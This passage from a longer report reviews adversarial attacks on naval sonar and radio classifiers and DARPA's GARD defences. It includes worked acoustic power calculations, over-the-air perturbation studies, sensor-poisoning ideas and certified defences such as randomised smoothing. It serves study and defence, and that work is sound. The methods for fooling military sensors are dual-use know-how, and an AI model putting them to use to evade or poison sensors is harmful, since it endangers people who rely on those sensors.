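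All of this takes minutes, and in simulated 30-knot runs the median warning was about five minutes when the run began at four miles and effectively zero when it began at one mile or less. An operator who has dismissed 50 false alarms this week may also spend the first minute assuming that this one is false too. An enemy could encourage that habit by sending harmless boats on fast, straight approaches.

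How the results are displayed also matters. In the transcript of CSIS's panel *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, Moore described the similar problem of picking out a hostile drone among balloons, rubbish and airliners, and relayed users' complaint that more screens made things worse. Using a score to reorder the contacts on the screen an operator already watches would probably help more than adding a separate alarm.

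## Misleading sonar and radio receivers

An attacker can mislead a camera by painting a hull, but misleading a passive sonar or radio receiver usually requires transmitting a signal, which the water or air alters on its way. Most published attacks on these receivers change the recorded data directly instead of transmitting a signal.

### From a waveform to a label

A passive sonar listens without sending out pulses. Its hydrophone, an underwater microphone, converts pressure into a voltage, which electronics sample thousands of times a second. According to *Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition Based on Supervised Feature-Separation Algorithm*, a ship's noise comes from its propulsion machinery, propeller, auxiliary machinery and water flowing past its hull. The engines and propeller produce tones at evenly spaced low frequencies, called harmonics. For example, a four-bladed propeller turning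 twice a second beats the water eight times a second and produces tones at 8, 16 and 24 hertz and so on. These patterns differ between classes of ship and sometimes between individual ships.

Software cuts the recording into short overlapping windows and calculates how much power each one contains at each frequency. Side by side, the results form a spectrogram, a picture with time on one axis and frequency on the other, in which a steady tone appears as a line. A convolutional network of the kind developed for photographs passes small filters over the picture, combines their responses layer by layer, and gives each class of ship a score. In symbols,

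s(t) → ŝ = 10 log₁₀|F s|² → Φ(ŝ) → "tanker",

where s is the recorded sound, F is the windowed Fourier transform and Φ is the network.

Sonar classifiers differ mainly in how they first represent sound. *Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks* (2025) describes a network that learns its own filters. *Modulation Feature Enhancement with a Multi-Stage Attention Network* (2026) uses a spectrum of how quickly the noise swells and fades, which brings out the rhythm of the propeller. An attacker who tunes a sound to one representation can't assume it will mislead a classifier that uses another.

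Ship-noise classifiers are also fragile without an attacker. The 2025 paper reports that accuracy still drops by double digits when the distance to the ship or the depth of the seabed differs from the training conditions. The starting accuracies may also be too high. *UniqueShip* (2026), which DARPA funded, tackles data leakage in the standard ship-noise benchmarks, where information from the test recordings gets into the training set. A network can then score well by recognising recordings it has effectively been trained on.

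Modulation recognition means working out how a transmitter encodes its data. This helps an eavesdropper identify the type of radio, or a jammer choose a suitable signal. A radio receiver records two numbers per sample, I and Q, which together give the strength and phase of the wave. *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (2026) describes a network that takes 1,024 samples of each, passes them through three convolutional layers and two further blocks, and picks one of six classes. A related task, radio fingerprinting, identifies an individual transmitter from tiny manufacturing flaws in its components.

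### What the channel does to a signal

Let x be the signal the receiver is trying to classify and v the signal the attacker adds. The receiver records

r = hₓ ∗ x + hᵥ ∗ v + n,

where n is background noise, each h describes the path from one emitter to the receiver, and ∗ (convolution) means adding together delayed and weakened copies of a signal. Under water there is a copy for the direct path, others for reflections off the surface and seabed, and more for combinations of the two. The attacker controls v but the network sees hᵥ ∗ v, and hᵥ changes as the waves and the vessels move.

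Small errors in hᵥ matter because of phase. Suppose a ship's tone arrives with amplitude 1 and the attacker's tone, at the same frequency, with amplitude 0.1. If the crests coincide, the power in that part of the spectrogram is 1.1² = 1.21, an increase of about 0.8 dB. If crests meet troughs, the power is 0.9² = 0.81, a decrease of about 0.9 dB. Sound at 500 hertz has a wavelength of about 3 metres in seawater, so changing the length of either path by 1.5 metres turns an intended increase into a decrease. The attacker can avoid this by adding sound where the spectrogram was quiet, but a person is more likely to notice new lines.

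The same difficulty arose earlier with speech recognition. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) reported altered recordings that fooled a speech-to-text model when supplied as files but not when played through the air. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) later described recordings that still worked after passing through a loudspeaker and microphone, and presented them as the first to do so against speech recognisers of that complexity. Attackers can therefore sometimes overcome the effects of the channel, at least indoors. They can average over different channels, just as they average over different views to make a painted pattern work from many angles.

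The sea distorts sound more than a room does. *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026), a survey, describes how sharp temperature gradients bend the paths of sound and how bubbles in ships' wakes create acoustic shadows and false targets. These effects cause errors in classifiers, but they also make an attacker's calculations less accurate and make it hard for defenders to generate realistic attacks for training.

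### A sonar example in decibels

Researchers state the strength of an added signal as a perturbation-to-signal ratio:

PSR = 10 log₁₀(Pᵥ / Pₓ) decibels,

where Pᵥ is the power of the perturbation and Pₓ that of the original signal. At 0 dB they are equally strong, at −10 dB the perturbation has a tenth of the power, and at −30 dB a thousandth. Some radio papers compare the perturbation with the background noise instead. To convert their figures, subtract the signal-to-noise ratio: a perturbation 10 dB below the noise, with a signal 10 dB above it, has a PSR of −20 dB.

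The relevant ratio is between the attacker's signal and the real one when they reach the receiver. In open water, sound spreads over a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance, so the level at r metres is 20 log₁₀(r) dB below the level one metre from the source. Suppose, for illustration, that a quiet ship one kilometre from a hydrophone emits 140 dB (on the standard underwater scale) and an attacker's loudspeaker emits 120 dB, a hundredth of the ship's power. The ship's sound loses 60 dB on the way and arrives at 80 dB.

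| Loudspeaker to hydrophone | Spreading loss | Level on arrival | PSR at the hydrophone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 m | 48 dB | 72 dB | −8 dB |
| 1 km | 60 dB | 60 dB | −20 dB |
| 4 km | 72 dB | 48 dB | −32 dB |
| 16 km | 84 dB | 36 dB | −44 dB |

Over four kilometres, the added sound falls to one sixteen-millionth of its power at one metre. To get back to −20 dB from there, the attacker would have to emit 132 dB, which takes 16 times the power. In general,

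PSR at receiver = PSR at source + 20 log₁₀(distance of ship / distance of loudspeaker).

The PSR therefore changes as the ship moves. If the ship closes to 500 metres while the loudspeaker stays at four kilometres, the PSR drops by another 6 dB. In shallow water, the surface and seabed confine the sound, so it weakens more slowly with distance, but they also produce more reflections to predict. A loudspeaker on the ship avoids most of these problems because its sound takes nearly the same path as the ship's noise, so the PSR stays constant at any range.

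### Attacks on ship-noise classifiers

Attacks on ship-noise recognition have been studied less than attacks on radio receivers, and the research began later. *Adversarial Attacks in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition with Deep Learning Models* (2023) describes itself as the first such study in the field. It fooled leading networks by adding small calculated changes to spectrograms of real underwater recordings. The altered spectrograms never existed as sound, so the experiment shows how sensitive the networks are more than what a submarine could achieve. Researchers have also attacked side-scan sonar images, which mine-hunting vehicles use, according to the review *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (2024). One of those attacks includes some physics by modelling how surfaces reflect sound.

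The most serious attempt to include the water comes from the US Naval Postgraduate School, with funding from the Office of Naval Research. Bassett, Van Dellen and Austin (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals*, imagined a submarine trying to slip past a fixed acoustic detector with the help of a separate sound source, the interferer. They distinguish logical access, where an attacker edits the classifier's input, from physical access, where the attacker can only act on the sensor's surroundings. Their interferer has physical access. They looked for the sound f(t) that maximises the detector's loss, subject to the wave equation

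∂²u/∂t² = c²∇²u + (sound from the interferer) + (sound from the submarine),

where u is the pressure at each point in the water and c is the speed of sound. The detector hears only the value of u at its own position. A further constraint restricts f to frequencies that a real loudspeaker can produce.

A direct search would need a new simulation of the whole region each time f changed. Because the wave equation is linear, Bassett and colleagues could instead compute once how a sound made at any point and time contributes to the signal at the detector. They stored the result and used it to obtain the received signal for each candidate f by a matrix multiplication. They report interfering signals that made several kinds of network misclassify the submarine, under a variety of physical conditions, while hardly changing the spectrogram.

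Their attacker, however, knows the detector's network, the positions of everything in the water, and the sound the submarine is about to make. A crew might predict the tones of its machinery well enough, but not the random hiss of flowing water. The simulated sea is also two-dimensional, so sound fades more slowly than in the table above. Sending the interferer's signal through simulated water is a real advance on editing spectrograms, but the simulation has no surface or seabed, so it leaves out the echoes that would probably cause an attacker the most trouble.

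### Attacks on radio classifiers

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked a system that tells apart ten transmitters using LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio standard for sensors and similar devices. They recorded 36,000 packets from each transmitter in an office, with a receiver two metres away in clear view, and trained three kinds of neural network on them. Without an attack, the convolutional network identified the right transmitter 97.6% of the time.

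An attacker with the weights and data cut that to 5.2% with a perturbation at −30 dB, using projected gradient descent, the repeated small steps familiar from camera attacks. Making packets appear to come from one chosen transmitter took more power. At −30 dB the network attributed 21.3% of packets to the chosen device, at −25 dB 71.6%, and at −5 dB, nearly a third of the signal's power, 98.9%. (The paper also reports 96.2% of packets misclassified at −54 dB, which is hard to reconcile with 94.8% at −30 dB when success supposedly rises with power.)

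Random noise of the same power had almost no effect. The straight-line approximation from the camera case explains why. If an attacker changes each of n input values by ε in the harmful direction, and the gradient has a typical size g for each value, the loss rises by about nεg. Noise of the same strength moves some values in the harmful direction and others in the opposite direction, so most of the effect cancels. The remaining change is about √n εg and is as likely to help the classifier as to hurt it. For a network with 2,048 input values, like the modulation classifier above, the calculated pattern has about 45 times the effect of noise. Noise would need 2,048 times the power, or 33 dB more, to change the loss as much. This is why a perturbation can be weaker than the background noise and still work.

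A separate perturbation for every packet is impractical, because the attacker would have to know the packet before it arrived. Ma and colleagues therefore also built universal perturbations, single patterns that work on most packets. In their most realistic test, the attacker had different transmitters and a different type of network from the victim's, and could start only after hearing the first two of the eight identical chirps that open a packet. Each chirp lasts about a millisecond, and the test added a further delay of up to a millisecond, so the pattern covered five or six chirps. At −18 dB, the pattern made the convolutional network misidentify 81.7% of packets, compared with about 0.4% for noise.

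The packets crossed a short, real radio link, but Ma and colleagues added the perturbations in software, after the receiver had turned each packet into a spectrogram designed to cancel out the effects of the channel. The −18 dB figure therefore compares two processed images and doesn't measure the power an enemy transmitter would need. They also simulated the delays. The result still shows convincingly that a perturbation built without the weights of the victim's network can transfer to that network.

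Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks*, sent perturbations over a physical channel using software-defined radios. They calculated one pattern for each type of modulation that worked on any message and at any starting time, and found that an emitter separate from the protected radio could also send it. Their experiment is better evidence than the LoRa study that such an attack can survive transmission.

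Other attacks assume access that an enemy is unlikely to have. *A Black-Box Query Adversarial Attack Method for Signal Detection Networks* reports an attack that reduced a detection network's mean average precision, a combined measure of missed and false detections, by 43.6%. The attacker doesn't need the network's weights but must query it many times, which is as hard to do with a warship's receiver as with a patrol boat's camera.

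Training can restore some of the lost accuracy. *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (2025) reports that its training method gave 25.8% higher accuracy than normal training under projected gradient descent attacks with the perturbation 10 dB below the noise. The tests also included data with fading, the random strengthening and weakening of radio signals as their reflections combine.

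### "Defeating Cognitive Sensors"

The US Navy has paid for work on misleading other countries' sensors as well as on protecting its own. In September 2019 the Naval Air Systems Command invited small companies to propose ways to exploit weaknesses in an adversary's neural-network sensors and, "by association", to protect American ones. The call, Navy SBIR's *Defeating Cognitive Sensors* (2019), covers sensors that keep training on unlabelled data while they operate. It lists radar and electronic warfare as possible applications and doesn't mention sonar. The Navy wanted bidders to consider "undetectable adversarial training techniques", which in this field means poisoning a sensor through what it observes.

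An attacker can gradually mislead a sensor that keeps learning from the signals it receives. Suppose the sensor stores a running average of some feature of a radar's pulses and gives each new observation a weight of 1%. If an attacker operating the radar changes that feature and holds it at a new value, the average moves about halfway to that value after 69 observations, because 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5. An attacker who makes the change gradually may never trigger an alarm for unusual behaviour. The attack requires time and an idea of what the sensor records, but not the model's weights or precise knowledge of the channel. Real cognitive sensors are more complicated than a running average, but any system that adapts to unlabelled signals has some version of this weakness.

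The call's known product is mainly defensive. The Navy SBIR/STTR Transition Program's *Defeating Cognitive Sensors* describes software to protect radars from jammers that learn, the result of work by the company Vadum that ran until September 2023. The software records how a jammer behaves, suggests a countermeasure, and then monitors the jammer's response. A second Vadum contract, which ran until June 2024, came closer to the original aim. Its software models a jammer's decision logic in order to exploit it, according to the same program's *Identifying and Characterizing Cognitive Sensor Systems in Tactical Environments*. Protecting a radar from an adaptive jammer can therefore mean misleading the jammer. Work under both calls could become classified, so the public summaries may give a lopsided picture.

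By 2024 the Navy had widened its interest from single sensors to whole autonomous aircraft. HigherGov's *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Autonomous Counter-Countermeasures* reproduces a call from April of that year, in which the Navy complained that research on AI weaknesses usually looks only at perturbed inputs. The Navy asked for tools that find vulnerabilities across development, integration and deployment, and for strategies to counter opponents' autonomous systems.

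In January 2025 the company Aptima announced STAR (System for Threat Analysis and Response), which it was building with PatchPlus Consulting to defend the Navy's autonomous aircraft. The announcement repeats several sentences of the 2024 call almost word for word, so the project very probably came from that call. Aptima's *‘STAR’ leverages large language models* (2025) describes a design in which one software agent based on a language model maintains an organised record of known attacks and defences, another writes test scenarios and code templates for a given aircraft's software, and a third turns the results into a report card. Aptima gave no results. STAR could be useful to developers who don't know the attack literature, but because it bases its tests on recorded attacks, it may do less well on attacks nobody has tried. A simulated test of a radio attack also has the same problem with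 channels as the experiments above.

### When an attack on the model beats jamming or a decoy

Navies already have a simpler method in jamming, which drowns a signal in noise and requires no knowledge of the classifier. In the sonar example, a jammer four kilometres away would need a source level of 152 dB to match the ship's sound at the hydrophone. An adversarial pattern that works at 20 dB below the ship's sound would need 132 dB, a hundredth of the power. The pattern may also go unnoticed, whereas a crew whose receiver is jammed knows that something is wrong and can often take a bearing on the source. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems* (2021) describes radio perturbations shaped to look like natural channel noise, which fooled a network trained to tell the two apart.

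A competent acoustic decoy would have been a tougher baseline than the noise that Ma and colleagues used. A decoy plays something like the sound of a real vessel, so it can deceive both human listeners and any classifier that has learned what the vessel sounds like. Its designers don't need the classifier's weights. The channel also degrades a decoy much less, because real ships' sounds suffer the same distortions and a good classifier has learned to recognise them anyway. The drawback is the power a decoy needs, since it has to be about as loud as the vessel it imitates.

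Sonar arrays make it harder to interfere using a loudspeaker separate from the submarine. An array combines many hydrophones to receive sound mainly from one direction at a time, which weakens sound from other bearings. This may reduce the signal from a loudspeaker off to one side by another 20 dB or so. The Naval Postgraduate School's simulation used a single detector, which could not do this. Placing the loudspeaker on the submarine avoids this loss but adds sound that a simple loudness detector could pick up.

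The clearest gain comes when a sender alters its own signal. In *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025), the sender adds a perturbation to its radio transmission so that an eavesdropper's neural network misclassifies the modulation. The signal and perturbation leave the same antenna and take the same path, so their relative strength is the same at every distance and they don't need to be synchronised. Jamming the eavesdropper instead could also drown out the signal for the intended recipient, and would reveal that someone was transmitting. The sender still has to guess what network the eavesdropper uses, and an eavesdropper who also identifies modulation by conventional signal processing may not be fooled.

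Without that advantage, attacking the model makes sense mainly when power is scarce, the enemy must not notice the attack, and the attacker has the model's weights or a good substitute for them. It also helps if no human operator is monitoring the signal. One of Bassett and colleagues' altered spectrograms would look almost unchanged to a sonar operator, who could well still report a submarine, but an unattended buoy that transmits only the model's label would report no submarine.

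## Building defences against deceptive inputs in the GARD programme

Most of the ship detectors and radio classifiers in the last two sections had no defence against the attacks that fooled them. DARPA ran a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) from 2019 until 2024 to develop such defences. It funded research on the defences and a shared set of tools to test them. The Pentagon later took over some of these tools.

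### DARPA's aims and targets

At the launch, DARPA (2019) described an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's model read as a 45 mph speed limit, and argued that existing defences protected only against specific attacks chosen in advance. In its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), the agency asked for a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences against whole classes of attack, and realistic tests. It planned 48 months of work in three phases, starting around December 2019. Every team had to defend models for still images and also for audio, video or both. Later phases would add stronger attackers and the use of several sensors at once, and each phase would include at least one physical test.

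DARPA excluded military systems and military data from the programme, which it considered basic research. It also excluded data theft, model inversion and ordinary cybersecurity. A navy would therefore benefit only if lessons from public photographs and recordings carried over to its own sensors. There was especially little earlier work relevant to sonar. DARPA's call stated that nobody had published a physical attack on audio models, although loudspeaker recordings that fooled a speech recogniser had appeared in 2018. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, Bruce Draper, who later managed GARD, hoped developers in the military, the rest of government and industry would all use its results, while a related programme would address the military more specifically.

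The call for proposals did not set the size of the awards. A University of Maryland team under Tom Goldstein received $3.1 million for four years, according to Maryland Today's *$3.1M Award Aims to Prevent Attacks on AI Security Measures*. Intel announced that it would lead another four-year, "multimillion-dollar" effort with Georgia Tech. IBM, MITRE, Google Research, the University of Chicago and the Virginia company Two Six Technologies built the test tools. The Pentagon requested $10 million for the programme in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, when the work would be over, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

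DARPA scored a defence by how much of the lost accuracy it recovered. Let N be a model's accuracy when nobody attacks it and P its accuracy under attack with no defence. Let M be its accuracy under attack with the new defence, and B its accuracy under attack with an existing one. The two main scores were

recovery = (M − P) / (N − P) and improvement = (M − P) / (B − P).

For images, the recovery target rose from 0.3 in the first phase to 0.7 and then 0.95, and the improvement target rose from 1.3 to 2 and then 3. If an attack cuts accuracy from 90% to 10%, a recovery of 0.95 means 86% accuracy under attack, which would be excellent. But if the existing defence already brings accuracy back to 50%, it recovers 40 percentage points, and even a perfect new defence would recover only 80. That is an improvement of 2, so no team could reach the improvement target of 3. For sound and video, the final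 improvement target was 100. In this example, a team could reach that only if the existing defence recovered less than one percentage point.

DARPA evidently expected the existing defences to do very badly. Its page on the programme, *GARD*, lists the tools the work produced but gives no scores against these targets.

### Adversarial training

As an example of an existing defence to beat, DARPA named the "Madry defense", after the researcher Aleksander Madry. This is a form of adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss J small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep it small on the worst version of each image:

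minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The part in square brackets is the attacker's search from the section on cameras, in which no pixel value may change by more than ε. The training program takes a batch of images, attacks the current model with them, and adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right answers on the attacked images. It then repeats the process with the next batch, attacking the adjusted model. Because the model learns to withstand the worst change the program can find, the protection extends to changes found by other methods within the same limit. This protection is not proven, because the program finds the inner maximum only approximately, and a more thorough search might find a change that still fools the model.

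The inner search makes training much slower. Each step of projected gradient descent takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the weight update takes another pair. With ten steps per image, training takes about 11 times as long as usual, so a one-day run takes 11 days. This delay matters to a navy that wants to retrain quickly after an enemy changes its paint.

According to NIST's taxonomy, adversarial training also tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary images. An invented example shows one way this happens. Suppose a model can tell warships from ferries by their outline, which gives the right answer 95% of the time, or by 100 faint, independent clues in the texture of the image. Each clue is a number that averages +0.3 for warships and −0.3 for ferries, with a scatter (standard deviation) of 1. One such clue is right only 62% of the time. The average of all 100 has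 a scatter of 0.1, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time, and ordinary training will favour this average over the outline.

An attacker who can shift every faint clue by 0.6 moves the average for a warship from +0.3 to −0.3, which cuts the model's accuracy to 0.1%. Changes that small don't alter the ship's outline, so adversarial training teaches the model to rely on the outline, and the model is then right 95% of the time with or without an attack. If all errors are equally serious, adversarial training is worthwhile once attackers alter more than about one image in 20. It can still be worthwhile for a port that sees only one attack a year, because missing the one attack boat is far more serious than mislabelling a ferry.

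The limit ε causes a different problem. DARPA noted in its call that adversarial training protects only against changes that are small on the measure chosen beforehand, so attacks that are small on some other measure still succeed. For example, a model trained to withstand faint changes across the whole image has not been trained to withstand a brightly coloured square on the hull.

### Randomised smoothing and its certified radius

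The Maryland team wanted defences that were mathematically proven to stop certain attacks. Randomised smoothing is one way to get such a proof, and it works with any classifier, however complicated.

The defender makes many copies of the image and adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The classifier labels all the copies, and the most common label becomes the answer. Write p_A for the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label and p_B for the probability of the runner-up. The answer then stays the same for every change δ whose size is less than

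R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The size of δ here is its Euclidean length, ‖δ‖₂, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because a normally distributed quantity has a 90% chance of falling below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean.

The formula holds because the noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and an attacker who moves the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud by r. If r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap so much that the share of copies with each label cannot change much. In the worst case, the top label's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ) and the second label's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). R is the distance at which these probabilities become equal.

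Take σ = 0.25, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, and suppose the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "warship" and 10% "ferry". Then

R = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.32.

At that distance, the worst case is a 50-50 tie. Any smaller change leaves the label at "warship", even if the attacker knows the model's weights and has unlimited computing power.

The radius is small in practice. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A radius of 0.32 spread evenly over them allows each value to change by about 0.0008, a fifth of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. More noise would give a larger radius, but it would also hide details that the classifier needs, so p_A would fall.

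The defender also can't know p_A exactly. If the classifier gives all 100,000 noisy copies the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 0.95 at σ = 0.25. At ten milliseconds per copy, this takes nearly 17 minutes for one image. A patrol boat could use fewer copies and accept a smaller radius. A related difficulty, which Zhang (2026) notes in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, is that methods that give meaningful guarantees for small models often don't scale cleanly to larger or more realistic settings.

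The certificate also guarantees only that the classifier's answer will stay the same, so randomised smoothing can certify an answer that was already wrong, such as a warship classified as a ferry.

### Why the radius does not cover a patch

Now suppose an attacker puts a colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels in the picture and changes every value under it by 0.5. The patch covers 50 × 50 × 3 = 7,500 values, so its size on the same measure is

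‖δ‖₂ = √(7,500 × 0.5²) = √1,875 ≈ 43.

That is about 135 times the certified radius. Changing just one of those 7,500 values by 0.5 would exceed 0.32. The proof therefore doesn't cover the patch, though the patch may still fail to fool the model. Extending the radius to 43 with the same 90% and 10% would take noise with a standard deviation of about 34. Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so that much noise would completely obscure any picture.

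Euclidean length poorly describes what an attacker with a printed patch can do. The attacker can change the colours as much as they like, but only in one place. Patch-specific certificates therefore cover changes of any strength within a limited area.

One design uses voting. The classifier labels a 224-pixel-wide image using only a vertical strip 19 pixels wide. It repeats this for all 224 positions of the strip, which wraps around at the edge, and the label with the most votes wins. A patch 50 pixels wide can touch at most 50 + 19 − 1 = 68 strips. If the attacker switches all 68 votes from the leading label to the runner-up, the lead shrinks by 136. A patch of this width therefore can't overturn a larger lead, whatever it looks like. For example, with 181 votes for "warship" and 43 for "ferry", the worst possible result is 113 to 111. Other designs make copies of the image with a different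 region covered in each, so that at least one copy hides the whole patch, and then compare the resulting labels.

These guarantees hold only for the maximum patch size and number of patches that the designer assumed, and a repainted hull breaks both assumptions. A classifier that uses only narrow strips also makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures. It does even worse on small ships. If a distant vessel occupies 40 of the 224 columns, most strips show only water and cannot produce a vote for any ship. Software could crop and enlarge the vessel first, but the certificate would then depend on a detector finding the vessel, which patches are good at preventing.

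Enlarging the image also enlarges the patch. The patches in Reifschneider's harbour study spanned about 35% of the shorter side of the boat's bounding box, or 78 pixels in a square 224-pixel crop. A patch that size touches up to 96 strips, so the correct label would need at least 209 of the 224 votes.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most published defences are supported by experiments instead of proofs, and many have failed soon after publication. In its 2019 call, DARPA described an arms race in which researchers answered each new defence with an attack that bypassed it. DARPA (2021) added that researchers often expected a defence to work against a range of attacks, then found that even minor variations defeated it. A common cause is that researchers had tested the defence only against attacks designed for an undefended model.

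Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before the classifier sees it. A very small change to a pixel almost always leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the calculated gradient is zero. An attack that relies on the gradient then fails, and the defence scores well in tests. But the classifier is still as easy to fool as before. Rounding turns a change from 0.54 to 0.56 into one from 0.5 to 0.6, which is five times as large. An attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient without it, change the image, and check the result with the rounding switched on. Researchers call this failure gradient masking.

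Other defences shift or resize the image at random. An attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, as patch designers already do for distance and weather. A third kind adds a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. If D is the detector's suspicion score, the attacker looks for

maximise J(θ, x + δ, y) − λ D(x + δ),

with λ setting how much weight to give to avoiding suspicion. This search favours inputs that the classifier gets wrong and the detector finds normal. DARPA accepted detection as one part of a defence but would not fund methods that relied on it alone.

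A fair test gives the attacker a full description of the defence and time to design an attack for it, because a defence can withstand every published attack and still fail against one designed for it. GARD's rules made such tests harder. DARPA restricted the programme to published attacks and told the teams that inventing new ones was out of scope, although the builders of the test platform could adapt published attacks to new scenarios.

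Zhang argues that this contest is unequal because an attack needs to work only once, on one version of a model and often under favourable conditions, whereas reviewers expect a defence to work across many models and datasets and against attackers who adapt. Zhang counted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. At security conferences the ratio was 189 to 90. The count measures what researchers publish, not which side is winning. It also depends on the choice of reviews, since the most lopsided ones were about particular kinds of attack and so naturally cited attack papers.

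### Armory, ART and APRICOT

GARD tried to improve testing by making it easier to repeat other people's tests. Draper compared the approach with cryptography, where people trust a method because many others have openly tried to break it. In December 2021 DARPA released the programme's tools to the public.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a library of ready-made attacks and defences. According to VentureBeat, IBM started it in 2018, before GARD began, donated it to the Linux Foundation in 2020, and continued developing it with GARD's support. It covers poisoning and model extraction as well as evasion.

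Armory, the shared test platform, runs the experiments. A researcher writes a configuration file that names the model, data, attack and defence, and Armory starts a software container with everything installed and stores the results. Attacks and defences have a standard form, according to the documentation reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*. A second team can therefore test the first team's defence against a different attack without rebuilding the experiment.

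APRICOT (Adversarial Patches Rearranged In Context) is a dataset of photographed patches for testing object detectors. The photographs include the effects of printing, angle and light, which makes them a more realistic test than patches added to images by software. However, nobody can alter a patch in an existing photograph to suit a new defence, so a detector that does well on APRICOT has resisted only old patches. Testing it against patches adapted to its defence still requires printing new ones.

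Google Research supplied a set of deliberately broken defences, which DARPA called "test dummies". Each represents a common idea that doesn't work, and researchers practise by finding out why. The set was probably the most direct remedy for the failures above, since the tools can run an attack but researchers must choose the right one.

### What the Pentagon received

In March 2024 Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office responsible for GARD, said that the agency had given some of the programme's tools and capabilities to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which spreads AI through the Pentagon. He explained in CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024) that the CDAO could then adapt them to military uses. He called the defences "state-of-the-art", though even state-of-the-art defences in this field can be rather weak.

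GARD's work is easiest to trace in the office's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), which provides software for testing models. In 2023 Two Six Technologies copied GARD's Armory as the starting point for a JATIC version and then changed it radically, according to the company's *Armory open-source strategy*. That version is now a public package called Armory-library. IBM made HEART, a selection from ART, for the Defense Department's test engineers, and IBM's *Introduction to HEART* describes it as part of JATIC. Slides in CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) give JATIC's initial focus as image classification and object detection, which would suit a ship's camera but not its sonar.

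Armory-library and HEART mainly measure how a model behaves under attack. A programme office can use them to find out that its ship detector fails, but making the detector more robust is separate work. None of these accounts mentions a fielded vehicle that runs a defence from GARD.

Two Six Technologies has stopped developing the original Armory, whose code last changed on 19 January 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms. The index's September 2025 record for Armory-library dates its last change to 14 July 2025. ART is more widely used. pepy.tech counted about 27,700 downloads of its package, *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, in 30 days, including automated ones, and in June 2026 still listed version 1.20.1 from July 2025 as the latest. The tracker OpenTrain recorded a change to ART's code in December 2025, so work continued after that release.

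ART itself has a security flaw. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, one component in versions up to 1.20.1 loads model files without blocking arbitrary Python objects. A hostile model file could therefore run code on the tester's computer. Red Hat Bugzilla (2026) listed no fixed version on 8 July, though the company's tracker may have been missing a fix. Testers who don't use the component are not exposed. Still, anyone who checks models from unknown suppliers should open them on an isolated machine, because a malicious model could attack through the testing tool.

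CDAO's *Analytic Tools* page still listed JATIC among the office's current programmes in July 2026. In November the Pentagon renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office, and ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that the office's existing programmes will continue.

### Recent results and combined defences

Results from 2025 suggest that defences help, but only partly. In the Plymouth group's tests, adversarial training removed only about a fifth of the error caused by phantom ships, and a related method restored some of the accuracy that radio classifiers lose under attack. Neither experiment involved an enemy at sea. When DARPA (2025) presented GARD's successor, SABER, to possible bidders in March 2025, it still described the operational security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems as "unknown".

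A real boat would need several defences at once, because the same enemy might paint a hull, tamper with training data and try to steal the model. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) studied combinations of such defences. They surveyed 35, including methods against evasion, poisoning and theft, and found that about 30% had no public code from their authors. They integrated 11 into a common system, which generated more than 700 combinations. For each combination, the system measures ordinary accuracy and how well each defence still works, then compares the results with those for the same combination minus one defence. Sharma and colleagues treated changes below 2% as negligible and those above 5% as severe.

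Researchers found that whether defences interfere with each other depends partly on the stage at which developers apply them and on their order within a stage. Suppose a model's owner wants to be able to prove theft, and so watermarks the model by adding specially marked training images that plant a harmless backdoor. A filter that removes suspicious training images may throw out the marked ones if it runs after the owner adds them. If it runs before, the watermark survives, but the marked images go unfiltered.

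Earlier studies mostly tested defences in pairs. Eleven defences make only 55 pairs, and adding a third defence or reversing the order can cause a pair that works well to fail. Sharma and colleagues ran their experiments with one small network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs only 32 pixels wide. A ship detector may have different conflicts from those they found. A navy would have to test the complete set of defences it intends to field, in the order it will apply them, and retest whenever it adds or replaces one.

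## Retraining mine-hunting vehicles on data from contested waters

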